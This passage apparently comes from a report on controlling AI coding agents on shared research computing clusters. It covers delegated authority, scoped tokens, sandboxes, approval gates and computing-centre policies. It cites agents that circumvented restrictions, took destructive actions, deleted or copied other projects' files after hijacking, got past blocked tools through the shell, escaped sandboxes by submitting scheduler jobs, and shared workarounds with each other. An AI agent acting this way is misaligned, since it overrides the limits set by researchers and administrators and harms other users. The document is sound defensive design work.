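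Rates from broader monitoring are much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's safety report on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's own monitoring, the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual replies). Over 1,000 tasks of 200 replies each, that rate would produce fewer than 20 circumventions, assuming the monitoring caught them all. But in a test of coding sessions for which the testers had written part of the model's output in advance, the same model took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time.

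The circumstances that led to the incidents are also more ordinary than the incidents themselves. Many research tasks turn out to be impossible, for example because a simulation will not converge with the permitted settings or a dataset lacks the variable that the question depends on. A chemistry agent in this position seems unlikely to attack another company, but it might well do something smaller, such as charging its next job to project B when project A runs out of computing time.

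The safeguards that were missing in July are often missing on clusters too. Users share temporary directories and software caches, where their agents could come across one another. A process running under a researcher's account can read any access key she has left in her files. AISI's security team noticed something odd within three days, but administrators may not spot unusual activity on a cluster that logs every action as the researcher's own.

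Someone has to set the request limit for each task. 200,000 requests are far too many for finding a school statistic, but a climate agent that collects daily files from an archive might legitimately need that many. Setting each limit takes effort, and a limit will sometimes interrupt a sound analysis.

The limits also have to hold against an agent that tries to get around them. A line in the prompt, or a confirmation that the agent can give itself, will prevent many mistakes, because an agent that has the wrong path is not trying to get past the check. But an agent stuck on its task may spend hours looking for a way around it, and at OpenAI the agents passed on what they found. The file system and the scheduler should therefore enforce the restriction on project B, using settings the agent has no rights to change. Someone also needs an external stop that can end the run without the agent's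 cooperation.

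## Whose authority an agent acts under

A file system can restrict an agent to project A only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from the researcher's. On most clusters it can't, because both come from the same account. A site can separate them in several ways, which differ mostly in how much the agent can access and how easily someone can revoke that access.

### What a login no longer settles

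An agent makes requests on a person's behalf, so authentication has to cover both the agent and the person, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains. Authorisation still determines what the requester may do. In delegation, a person passes some of her rights to an agent for a task, and those rights are the agent's delegated authority. Attribution links a completed action to the person and the agent behind it.

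For a person at a keyboard, one login settles most of this. With an agent, any of the four can work while another fails.

When the hijacked agent copied project C's files in the earlier example, authentication and authorisation both worked. Delegation failed because nothing turned the researcher's limit to project A into a rule a computer could enforce.

Now suppose she does delegate work on A, and the agent overwrites a table of A's results. The agent had the authority to do this, but attribution fails because the log gives only her name, so a colleague can't tell whether she or the agent changed the table. If an administrator instead gives an agent its own account but adds it to C's group by mistake, the log shows which agent opened C's files, but that agent should not have had access to them.

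Authentication is the weak point when several agents share a key, because a service can check that the key permits a read request but cannot identify which agent sent it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Research centres may differ, though probably not because they have more staff to manage identities.

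### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the researcher's account with all its permissions. South calls this impersonation because the services the agent uses can't distinguish it from the researcher.

She can instead give the agent a scoped token, a short-lived credential that permits only named operations on named resources. A well-designed token identifies her as the person whose rights are in use and the agent as the party using them.

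The site can also give the agent its own identity, as it might for a backup program. That identity has separate permissions, and an administrator can disable it without affecting the researcher's account.

| | Full account | Scoped token | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the researcher can | Only what the token names | Whatever the site gives the identity |
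| Whom the log names | The researcher | The researcher and the agent | The agent, and the researcher if the site records the link |
| How to withdraw access | Suspend her account | Revoke the token | Disable the identity |
| Main weakness | Far more access than the task needs | Works only where services check tokens | Can gain or keep access that she lacks |

A site can combine the last two, because an agent with its own identity can also carry a token to act for a particular person.

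### The rule for delegated authority

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as part of the user's authority, given under stated conditions and bounded by the organisation's policy. In terms of sets, let U be everything the user may do, T everything the task's grant allows, and S everything the site's policy allows agents to do. The agent's authority is then

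D = U ∩ T ∩ S

Each element is an operation on a resource, such as "read A's images". "Read" alone would be too coarse, because permission to read a file does not necessarily include permission to send it anywhere.

The researcher with three projects might grant her agent the right to read project A's data, write to A's results directory, request measurements for A, and submit jobs of up to 300 node-hours each (a node-hour is one node used for one hour). She has 1,000 node-hours left. The site lets agents use ordinary project data, bars them from restricted data, and caps each agent job at 200 node-hours. She also ticks project D by mistake when preparing the grant, although she isn't a member of it.

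| Request | User's rights | Task's grant | Site's policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Overwrite A's raw images | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read B's files | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read C's files | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Submit a 250-node-hour job for A | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read D's files | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which should receive only the parts of the first agent's authority that the subtask needs. If D₁ is the first agent's authority and T₂ is the grant for the subtask, the second agent's authority is D₂ = D₁ ∩ T₂. For example, an agent that only draws plots might get permission only to read A's results directory.

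If a hostile file hijacks the plotting agent, that agent can still get around the limit by asking the first agent, which has the authority to submit jobs, to submit one. *AI Security and Safety*, the US Energy Department's guidance for Genesis Mission teams, therefore tells teams to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and warns that a request from another agent does not carry that agent's authority.

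Writing T in advance is harder. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent often finds out what it needs only by starting work. If the calibration file for A's detector turns out to be in B's directory, a strict grant stops a valid analysis until the researcher extends the grant. A grant for all of A and nothing outside it seems a reasonable starting point, because project boundaries already exist on the cluster and most tasks stay within one project. Like a sandbox around A, this grant leaves A's own results exposed.

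### The life of a scoped token

Tokens usually carry a researcher's grant of authority to the services that must enforce it, for example when her agent needs to submit jobs for project A.

1. The site registers the agent's program with an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. If anyone can register a program anonymously, as some MCP set-ups have allowed, nobody is accountable for it.
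2. The researcher logs in, sees what the agent is requesting, and agrees to it.
3. The server issues a signed token. Its fields identify her, the agent, the service that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the time of expiry, perhaps an hour later.
4. The agent's program attaches the token to each request. The model never needs to see it, and keeping it out of the transcript means that injected text can't make the model repeat it.
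5. The job service checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for this service, and whether it covers the request. It should also check her current rights and the site's policy, since either may have changed since the server issued the token.
6. When the token expires, the program asks for another. The server supplies one only if the grant still stands.
7. To revoke access early, the researcher or an administrator withdraws the grant at the server.

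How fast revocation works depends on how services check tokens. A service that checks the token with the authorization server on every request can reject it as soon as it is revoked, but each request takes longer and fails if the server is down. A service that checks only the signature and expiry is faster, but will accept a revoked token until it expires. With one-hour tokens, a hijacked agent could keep working for up to an hour after revocation. South suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential permits, to limit the damage if revocation comes late. Revoking a token doesn't cancel jobs that the scheduler has already accepted, so someone has to cancel those separately.

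Handovers between agents involve a similar trade-off. The first agent can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token for the second, which keeps revocation in one place but adds a delay. Some newer token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let the first agent narrow its own token without contacting the server. These formats suit agents that create many helpers, but South describes revocation along a chain of such tokens as largely unsolved.

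A stolen token usually works for whoever holds it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

On a cluster, a token restricts only requests to services that check it. An ordinary file system instead checks which account a process is running under. If an agent holds a token for project A but also has a command line under the researcher's account, it can open project C's files directly without presenting the token. A site that wants tokens to limit an agent therefore has to run the agent somewhere without that direct access.

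### What the standards contribute

OAuth is the standard for letting a program use part of someone's access without her password, and it covers most of the steps above. MCP uses OAuth, but only between the agent and the MCP server. This doesn't cover the server's own access to the cluster, so a narrow token is of little use if the server runs with an administrator's credentials and doesn't check who is making the request. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well but has no adequate way to verify a chain of handovers.

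OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and lets a service verify who has logged in. CILogon extends this across research institutions, so a scientist can log in to a shared facility with her university account. CILogon identifies the scientist but not which of her agents is acting, so the facility has to determine that itself.

SPIFFE gives an identity to a running program. An issuing service checks properties of the process, such as where it is running, then gives it a short-lived certificate. The certificate can prove that a request came from the site's approved agent program, but it grants no permissions and can't show that the agent is still doing what the researcher asked. SPIFFE also relies on the site controlling the machines, so it is harder to use between a university and a national laboratory than within either.

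### Should an agent have a separate identity?

In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping agents under the user's identity. PegasusAI Studio is a web-based workspace where scientists build and run workflows with coding agents such as Claude Code. When a scientist logs in through CILogon, the platform starts a container (an isolated software environment) for her alone and creates a token that identifies her to HTCondor, a scheduler similar to Slurm. Every process in the container, including the agent, runs under her identity.

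The platform has no service account for agents, so an agent can't access any of the facility's resources that its user can't. The facility can also keep the login, accounting and scheduling systems it already trusts. After two runs of a workflow to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images failed, the agent diagnosed the fault, rebuilt the missing software images with the user's approval, and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then completed under the user's scheduler identity.

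Where possible, DOE wants agents to have scoped identities of their own instead of a person's full account, so that an institution can limit, attribute and revoke their actions separately. It also tells teams to assume that a coding agent will read or write any file it can find. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from national cyber agencies similarly recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges.

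Thareja and colleagues want to prevent an agent from having more access than its user, whereas DOE wants it to have less. Giving the agent its own identity and also checking each of its requests against the user's current rights would satisfy both.

Ordinary clusters can't easily do this, because the file system checks one identity per process. A site can come close by creating a separate account for the agent and adding it only to project A's group. But if the researcher leaves the project and nobody removes the agent's account, the agent keeps access that she has lost. PegasusAI Studio avoids this problem, which may become common if accounts multiply. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one.

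In PegasusAI Studio, an agent can run as the user without having access to everything she can access. The container gives the agent a home directory on the platform's own storage, so it cannot access project C's files unless someone makes them available there. The container sets this limit, so the protection depends on what people choose to put inside it.

The design sacrifices attribution more than anything else. When the agent submits a job, the scheduler records it as the user's, and the user's settings determine whether the platform keeps the text of prompts and tool calls. An investigator might therefore know whose agent could have acted but not whether it did.

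Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for PegasusAI Studio is also limited. Its users have mostly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the software, and the version for existing clusters has run only on a three-node test system. None of the case studies involved a hijacked agent, so they show that the identity chain works but provide little evidence of how well it would limit the damage from one.

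### A job that outlives the session

Suppose the agent submits a simulation on Friday afternoon and the researcher logs out. The job starts on Sunday and runs for 30 hours. The agent should then read the output and submit the next simulation.

Under her full account, this usually works without special arrangement, because the scheduler records whose job it is. Her authority also has no built-in expiry. Even removing her from A's group on Monday may not stop the running job, because a Linux process keeps the group memberships it started with.

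A token that expires when her session ends would create the opposite problem, because the agent could not submit the second job. PegasusAI Studio creates a new scheduler token each time she starts a session, so renewal depends on her coming back. This is a sensible default for supervised work but awkward for a campaign that lasts several weeks.

An agent with its own identity handles this better. It can authenticate itself on Monday night and obtain a new one-hour token under a grant that ends the following Friday. If she withdraws the grant on Sunday, the next renewal fails and her own account keeps working. The scheduler should check the grant both when the agent submits the job and when the job starts. Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed work can run after its approval has ended.

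An agent identity that stays valid while nobody is watching is a security risk. South warns that an attacker who takes over such an identity can keep using it across several systems, and that revoking one token is not enough. The site has to be able to remove the identity everywhere.

### An agent that a team shares

Suppose a group adds an agent to its chat channel. The researcher belongs to A, B and C, a postdoc belongs to A and B, and a student belongs only to A.

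If the agent runs under the researcher's account, the student can ask it a question and get an answer drawn from C. South gives the example of a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a shared channel and reveals salaries. Giving the agent its own identity doesn't solve this by itself. If an administrator adds that identity to all three groups so that it can help everyone, the agent again gives the student access he doesn't have himself.

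The intersection rule still applies, but U must now be the rights that everyone in the channel shares, which leaves only A. The postdoc could ask about B in a private conversation, as long as the agent doesn't carry what it read there back into the channel. Checking each new request wouldn't catch such a leak, because the agent would be repeating something it already remembers, so it needs a separate memory for each level of access. According to South, no widely used protocol supports agents that serve several people at once.

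PegasusAI Studio avoids the problem by admitting only the owner and the platform's administrators to each container. Each group member would use a separate agent and put results in A's shared directory, where the permissions are already set correctly. This is less convenient but probably better for most research groups for now.

### The NIST concept paper

NIST may eventually offer more detailed instructions. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project's five areas of interest are telling agents from people, authorising agents, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking where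 their prompts and data come from. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It lists office work, security analysis and software deployment inside an organisation as possible use cases, but not a shared scientific cluster. It also leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although research facilities serve users from many institutions.

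Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), has a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. A draft project description is still to come.

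NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject, with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In a post that draws on the public comments, NIST describes many of the problems with agents as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes much the same point about a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the meeting, and one session dealt with tracing delegation.

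## Tool permissions, sandboxes and human approval

Limiting an agent's authority to project A has no effect unless some part of the system refuses requests outside that project. Tool permissions determine which operations are available to the agent. A sandbox determines which files, network destinations and programs it can reach. An approval gate determines when it must wait for a named person to approve the exact action it has proposed.

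These controls are easy to confuse because they may all appear on the same settings page in a coding agent, but they would have had different effects on the agent that deleted project B's directory overnight. Without a tool that could delete files, the agent could not have requested the deletion. In a sandbox limited to project A, it could have issued the command, but the command would have failed. With an approval gate, the deletion would have gone ahead if the researcher had clicked "yes".

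A sandbox can cover gaps in tool permissions and approval gates. Removing an agent's delete tool does little if the agent still has a shell (a general command line), because it can use the shell to run any program, including one that deletes files. An approval gate works only if the reviewer reads each request before approving it.

### Why an instruction is not a control

DOE tells Genesis Mission teams that the operating system, the scheduler or some other program outside the model must block forbidden actions, and that a line in the prompt such as "never delete files" is not an access control.

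*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model did not follow an explicit instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28 reports, the agent's program had shortened a long transcript to make room and removed the instruction along with other old text. A better model would not fix this, because it would not receive the instruction either.

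These reports show how failures happen but not how often, because few people write a report when an agent follows its instructions. Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent some mistakes. For example, the sample file in NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* includes a rule that agents must never search a shared file system from its top-level directory, because a search that is harmless on a laptop can slow the system for every user.

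### Child processes and submitted jobs

When an agent runs a build command, that command starts a compiler, which starts other programs, and one of them may be a script that nobody on the project wrote. The agent's program handles only the original command, so the rules it applies to its own file-reading tool do not cover these child processes. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the shell provided a way around such rules. For instance, some agents printed a file with an ordinary shell command after the built-in tool blocked access to it.

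Several products try to block harmful commands by checking each command against a list of patterns, in some cases more than 100. But a filter that blocks the usual delete command does not block a line of Python that deletes the same file.

A sandbox enforced by the operating system is stronger. Before a command runs, the agent's program has the operating system restrict the process, and every child process inherits the restriction. NERSC, the Berkeley computing centre, warns users that a boundary is much weaker than it appears if subprocesses do not inherit it.

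On a cluster, this inheritance ends at the scheduler, because a submitted job is not a child of the agent's process. The scheduler starts it later, on another node, under the researcher's account and with all her group memberships. An agent confined to project A could therefore submit a job that copies project C's files, then read the copies. To prevent this, the site has to confine the job as well, for example by making the submission tool run every agent job in a container that holds only A's files. A coding agent's built-in sandbox does not confine submitted jobs, and this is probably the most important difference between working on a cluster and on a laptop.

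Sandboxes can also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit, often because it blocked tasks such as running test suites, building software or using graphics processors. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people switch the sandbox off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

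### Narrow operations in place of a shell

DOE advises teams to begin with read-only access and add only what the current task needs. When an agent needs to act, a narrow operation, such as submitting a job, is safer than a shell, because a shell command is free text that can do almost anything. If a job request has separate fields for the script, the number of nodes and the time limit, ordinary code can check it before passing it on.

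*Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted access for AI agents at Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, with the GlueX experiment as its case study. Agents could search widely among the data and documents that the requesting user may see, but they would get no general shell and no database passwords. To process data, an agent would have to request a registered workflow. Each workflow would have an owner with scientific authority over it, a fixed version, defined inputs and outputs, a known software environment, limits on its parameters, and a record of each run. Common use within a group would not be enough to qualify a script.

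The proposal also separates suggesting a change from making it. An agent could draft a correction to a run's record, and the system would store the draft in a form that nobody can alter. A person would then approve that exact draft. The agent would normally have no tools for approving calibrations, publishing records or changing who has access.

GlueX's existing software shows why the parameters of a tool call need checking. Its service for requesting simulations passes set-up instructions as shell commands inside a free-text comment field, so an agent permitted only to request a simulation might in effect be able to run shell commands.

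The registry does not exist yet, and someone would have to own and update every workflow in it. It suits repeated processing much better than exploration, where a scientist often doesn't know the next step until she has seen the last result. For exploration, a shell inside a sandbox with no network access seems a fair compromise.

*ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a working system that implements some of these controls. It runs a coding agent on the researcher's laptop. The researcher logs in to the cluster once, with a password and second factor, and the agent's tools reuse that connection for up to eight hours. The model runs at an outside provider and holds no credentials. The system's submission tool, hpcrun, takes a job request in fixed fields and checks it against the site's rules before anything reaches the scheduler.

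The researchers tested the checker on 30 requests that broke a rule. Some hid the violation, for example behind six megabytes of padding or in a line break inside the job's name. The checker rejected 29 and held the other for a person to review, because it asked for 10 node-hours and the limit for automatic approval was 8. The checker also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate requests, because it only matches words and all three contained text describing a forbidden action, such as a README telling users what not to do.

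The checker performed well, but these results do not show that ASCEND can confine an agent. The agent still has a shell under the researcher's account and can submit jobs directly, as it did in all four scientific cases that Liu and colleagues report. The researcher also owns the policy files, so anything running under her account can edit them. To enforce a check like this, the site would have to make it the agent's only route to the scheduler.

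ASCEND's budget limit also applies to each request separately. An agent could submit 100 jobs of 7 node-hours each and use 700 node-hours without reaching the limit. DOE recommends caps for the whole task, including caps on the number of jobs, cost, running time and number of files changed. The run should stop when it reaches a cap, without asking the model whether to continue.

### Permissions for the three-project agent

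The table below applies these rules to the researcher whose agent works on project A. The site already limits each agent job to 200 node-hours. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Operation | Tool permission | Enforced limit | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's data | Read and search | A's directory, read-only | Not needed |
| Read B's or C's files | None | Neither directory exists in the container | Not offered |
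| Run analysis code | Shell inside the container | No network access for commands | Not needed |
| Write results | Write to one new directory in A | 500 files | Before results move to A's shared directory |
| Change or delete A's raw data | None | Read-only | Not offered |
| Submit a job | Request with checked fields | 200 node-hours per job; 400 node-hours and 20 jobs per task; same container on the compute nodes | For a new or changed script, or above 20 node-hours |
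| Install software | None | Only what the container already holds | Not offered: she rebuilds the container |
| Request a measurement | Propose one for A | Request waits in the instrument's queue | Every time |
| Send data elsewhere | None | Only the agent's program can connect out, and only to the model provider | Not offered |

The cap on the whole task matters because she has 1,000 node-hours left. With only the per-job limit, five jobs could use them all. Slurm can enforce a total cap for an account, which is another reason to give the agent its own.

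"Not offered" means that the agent cannot ask for access. If it later needs a calibration file from B, she can copy that one file into A herself. This is less convenient than a pop-up for approving access to B, but people approve such requests very readily.

The agent can still waste 400 node-hours, fill its own directory with wrong results, and send anything it reads in A to the model provider.

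### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. If only the last of 500 requests is dangerous, someone who carefully reads the first 499 learns mainly that reading them was a waste of time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) reviews earlier research on browser warnings, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention.

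The largest measurement of human approval for coding agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

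Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A scientist whose thesis data is in the directory would presumably check more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are surely harmless, so the 97% proves little by itself. However, 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so Claude Code often acts without asking for approval.

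Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Those who knew of such problems may simply use agents more, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these figures are self-reported.

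Standing rules let people decide once instead of hundreds of times, but they may protect less well than reviewing each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. People who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes.

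Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people who have already set rules see a request as safer. In a third group, a model decided which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, and users approved 46% of them.

This is a good reason for a research programme to reserve "ask" for a few actions and settle the rest in advance. DOE similarly advises that if people are approving a steady stream of requests unread, the team should tighten permissions so that fewer actions need approval. An automated check can take over much of the routine reviewing, but it works better as an addition to a sandbox around A than as a replacement for one. As Willison points out, a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

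### What an approval screen has to show

DOE warns teams not to rely on an approval button that does not show the exact action and its parameters. A request to "run the next analysis step" specifies neither, so the agent could do almost anything once a person approves it.

Even when approvers see the exact command, they may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes to clear out old build files and recompile. In one workspace, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a configuration file there defines "clean" differently.

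Their system, Caper, runs the command first and asks afterwards:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container the agent works in.
2. It runs the command there, with the network off, and records what the command does.
3. It reduces the record, often tens of kilobytes, to a short report of files changed, protected files read and connections attempted.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
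5. If that model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In 102 test tasks in which a harmless-looking tool hid a damaging action, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper's reviewer is a model, but a person could read the same report.

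This approach suits small commands better than cluster jobs. A 200-node-hour simulation is too large to run in full as a test before approval, though a short trial on a few images would show which files the job touches. Restoring a snapshot also cannot reverse the effects of anything that has left the container.

Zhong and colleagues move user approval to the end of the task with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents shown a summary of their own changes noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. With this system, a researcher would review changes once per task instead of dozens of times. YoloFS protects only files, so it would not restore node-hours already used or recall data already sent out.

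Before a researcher approves her agent's next job, a useful screen might show her that it will use 4 nodes for 24 hours, or 96 node-hours, and that the task has 310 node-hours left. It would also show which project will be charged, which directories the job can read and write, and which lines of the script have changed since she last approved it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without reading them. The approval should cover only that version of the script with those settings. If the agent edits either afterwards, it has to ask for approval again.

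Users seem to think harder about plans than about single commands, judging by how many plans they reject. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a design in which the user makes one decision on a plan instead of approving each step. This works only if something then enforces the plan. If the researcher approves "fit the model on 20 image sets", the submission tool should accept 20 jobs with those inputs and refuse the twenty-first.

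### Approving code one could not have written

A scientist may ask an agent for code she couldn't write herself, such as a program that runs on several graphics processors. If she can't understand the code, her approval may be a poor safeguard.

Some evidence suggests that using an agent makes this worse. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic examples. Students who used the agent finished with more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but a newer model that writes longer programs is unlikely to make them easier to understand.

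Even people who can read the code often don't have time to review it. In the survey of developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce. So meaningful approval can't require reading every line, even for expert programmers.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no training in software engineering who used agents to build the systems that run a healthcare practice. She judged new features by trying them on a private copy of the site. The agents could not reach production data, and nothing went live until she approved it. She did not trust a test just because it passed, so she also had the agents recreate known failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

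This worked well for anything she could see on a screen, but badly for things she could judge only from a report. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One report's pass rate excluded checks that had not returned a result. The study covers one person and one system, and it does not establish that the software was secure.

Scientists have an advantage in reviewing an agent's work because they often know what a correct answer looks like. In one of the ASCEND cases, the agent rewrote a 12,693-line landslide and debris-flow simulator to run on many processor cores. The researchers required the new version's output to match the old one's bit for bit. A geologist could set and check that requirement without understanding parallel programming. The new version cut a production run from about twelve hours to about two. Small differences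 between the versions during the rewrite also revealed two errors in the original program, one of which had been erasing parts of the flow.

But the original program's output also matched on the researchers' test case, even though its error changed the results of a longer run. Comparing outputs can therefore miss errors that affect only untested cases.

A person can therefore meaningfully approve what code she can't read may reach and how much it may cost, and she can check whether its results pass a test she understands and has seen fail. She can't vouch that the code does nothing else, and she shouldn't be asked to on the approval screen. The sandbox has to limit what else the code can do. If the job's container holds no files from project C, for example, her inability to read the code doesn't put C's data at risk.

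### What computing centres allow

Computing centres have reached quite different conclusions about agents. The table runs roughly from the most permissive to the strictest.

| Centre | What agents may do | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Authorised project work; running without prompts only in an isolated container | The user's own settings |
| Purdue | Routine work, with real computation going through Slurm under a time limit | Published settings that deny the most dangerous operations |
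| LUMI (draft guide) | Run, preferably in a container; no outside service may start work | Staff may end processes or block accounts |
| Southern California | Run under the centre's safety layer, which asks before submitting a job | Rules that users cannot edit, a live check and a log |
| NCAR | Run commands that the user has approved; no automatic acceptance | The user |
| Wisconsin | Help prepare and troubleshoot jobs; no long unattended runs | The user |
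| Arizona | Run commands that the user has approved; no independent job submission | Staff may end the agent and its jobs |

NERSC treats the agent as an extension of the user, who is responsible for everything it does. NERSC recommends "workspace-write" mode, in which the agent can change files only in its working directory but can read everything the user can. This approach requires little of the centre and lets researchers work quickly, but it relies on thousands of people configuring their own agents properly.

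Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* describes the centre's stance as "proactive engagement, not prohibition", on the grounds that researchers already use AI agents. The centre supplies MCP servers and files describing its clusters so that agents stop inventing module names and writing scripts for the wrong scheduler. Its staff have to keep this material up to date. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* also tells users to make their agents pause before any destructive action.

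The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits any workflow in which an agent acts repeatedly, without approval of each action, until it reaches a goal. One of its examples is an agent that changes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again. The policy does not count safeguards written only in prompts as oversight. The university's reasons are that agents can behave unpredictably and get around safeguards, and that staff may struggle to reconstruct what happened. These are all true, and on a shared machine the harm may fall on other users who never agreed to the risk.

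The ban can slow research considerably. In another ASCEND case, a job failed because of a planted error, and the agent had a corrected version running 29 seconds later. At Arizona, a person would have to approve the correction and the new job. If the job fails at 1 a.m. and she checks it at 9 a.m., she has lost eight hours, and a program with several faults could take most of a week. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but they chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from other customers.

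Arizona's policy also depends heavily on people approving individual commands, which is what they seem to do worst. But it keeps a person present and slows the agent down, so a mistake is less likely to be repeated hundreds of times overnight. The policy is difficult to enforce because a job submitted by an agent looks like one the user typed. The university says it may act on behaviour "consistent with" an autonomous agent, but an ordinary script that submits jobs in a loop could also fit that description.

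NSF NCAR and Wisconsin's CHTC do not ban agents, but they expect a person to supervise them. NCAR tells users not to let agents run commands automatically on shared systems, partly because a runaway loop could use up their allocation. CHTC wants users to treat agents as "guided assistants" and start them from a specific project directory.

The operators of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, are most concerned about load and access. According to a preview version of LUMI's *AI agent guide*, tools may not query the scheduler every few seconds, because this has made it unresponsive in the past. Letting an outside service start work under a user's account also counts as credential sharing. Researchers may therefore run an agent on their own laptops, as in ASCEND, but may not use a company-hosted agent that submits jobs itself.

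The University of Southern California has built the most enforcement of its own. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safety layer that the centre installs for Claude Code and Codex on its clusters, with settings that only administrators can change. A script checks each shell command or file action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user, and logs the answer. It blocks heavy computation on login nodes and shows users each job script before submission. Staff tested it with hundreds of artificial tool calls and more than sixty realistic scenarios. Editing and routine commands go through without a prompt, so users lose little time. However, users can still install their own copy of an agent outside these settings, and the centre says that a hard boundary would also need network and credential controls.

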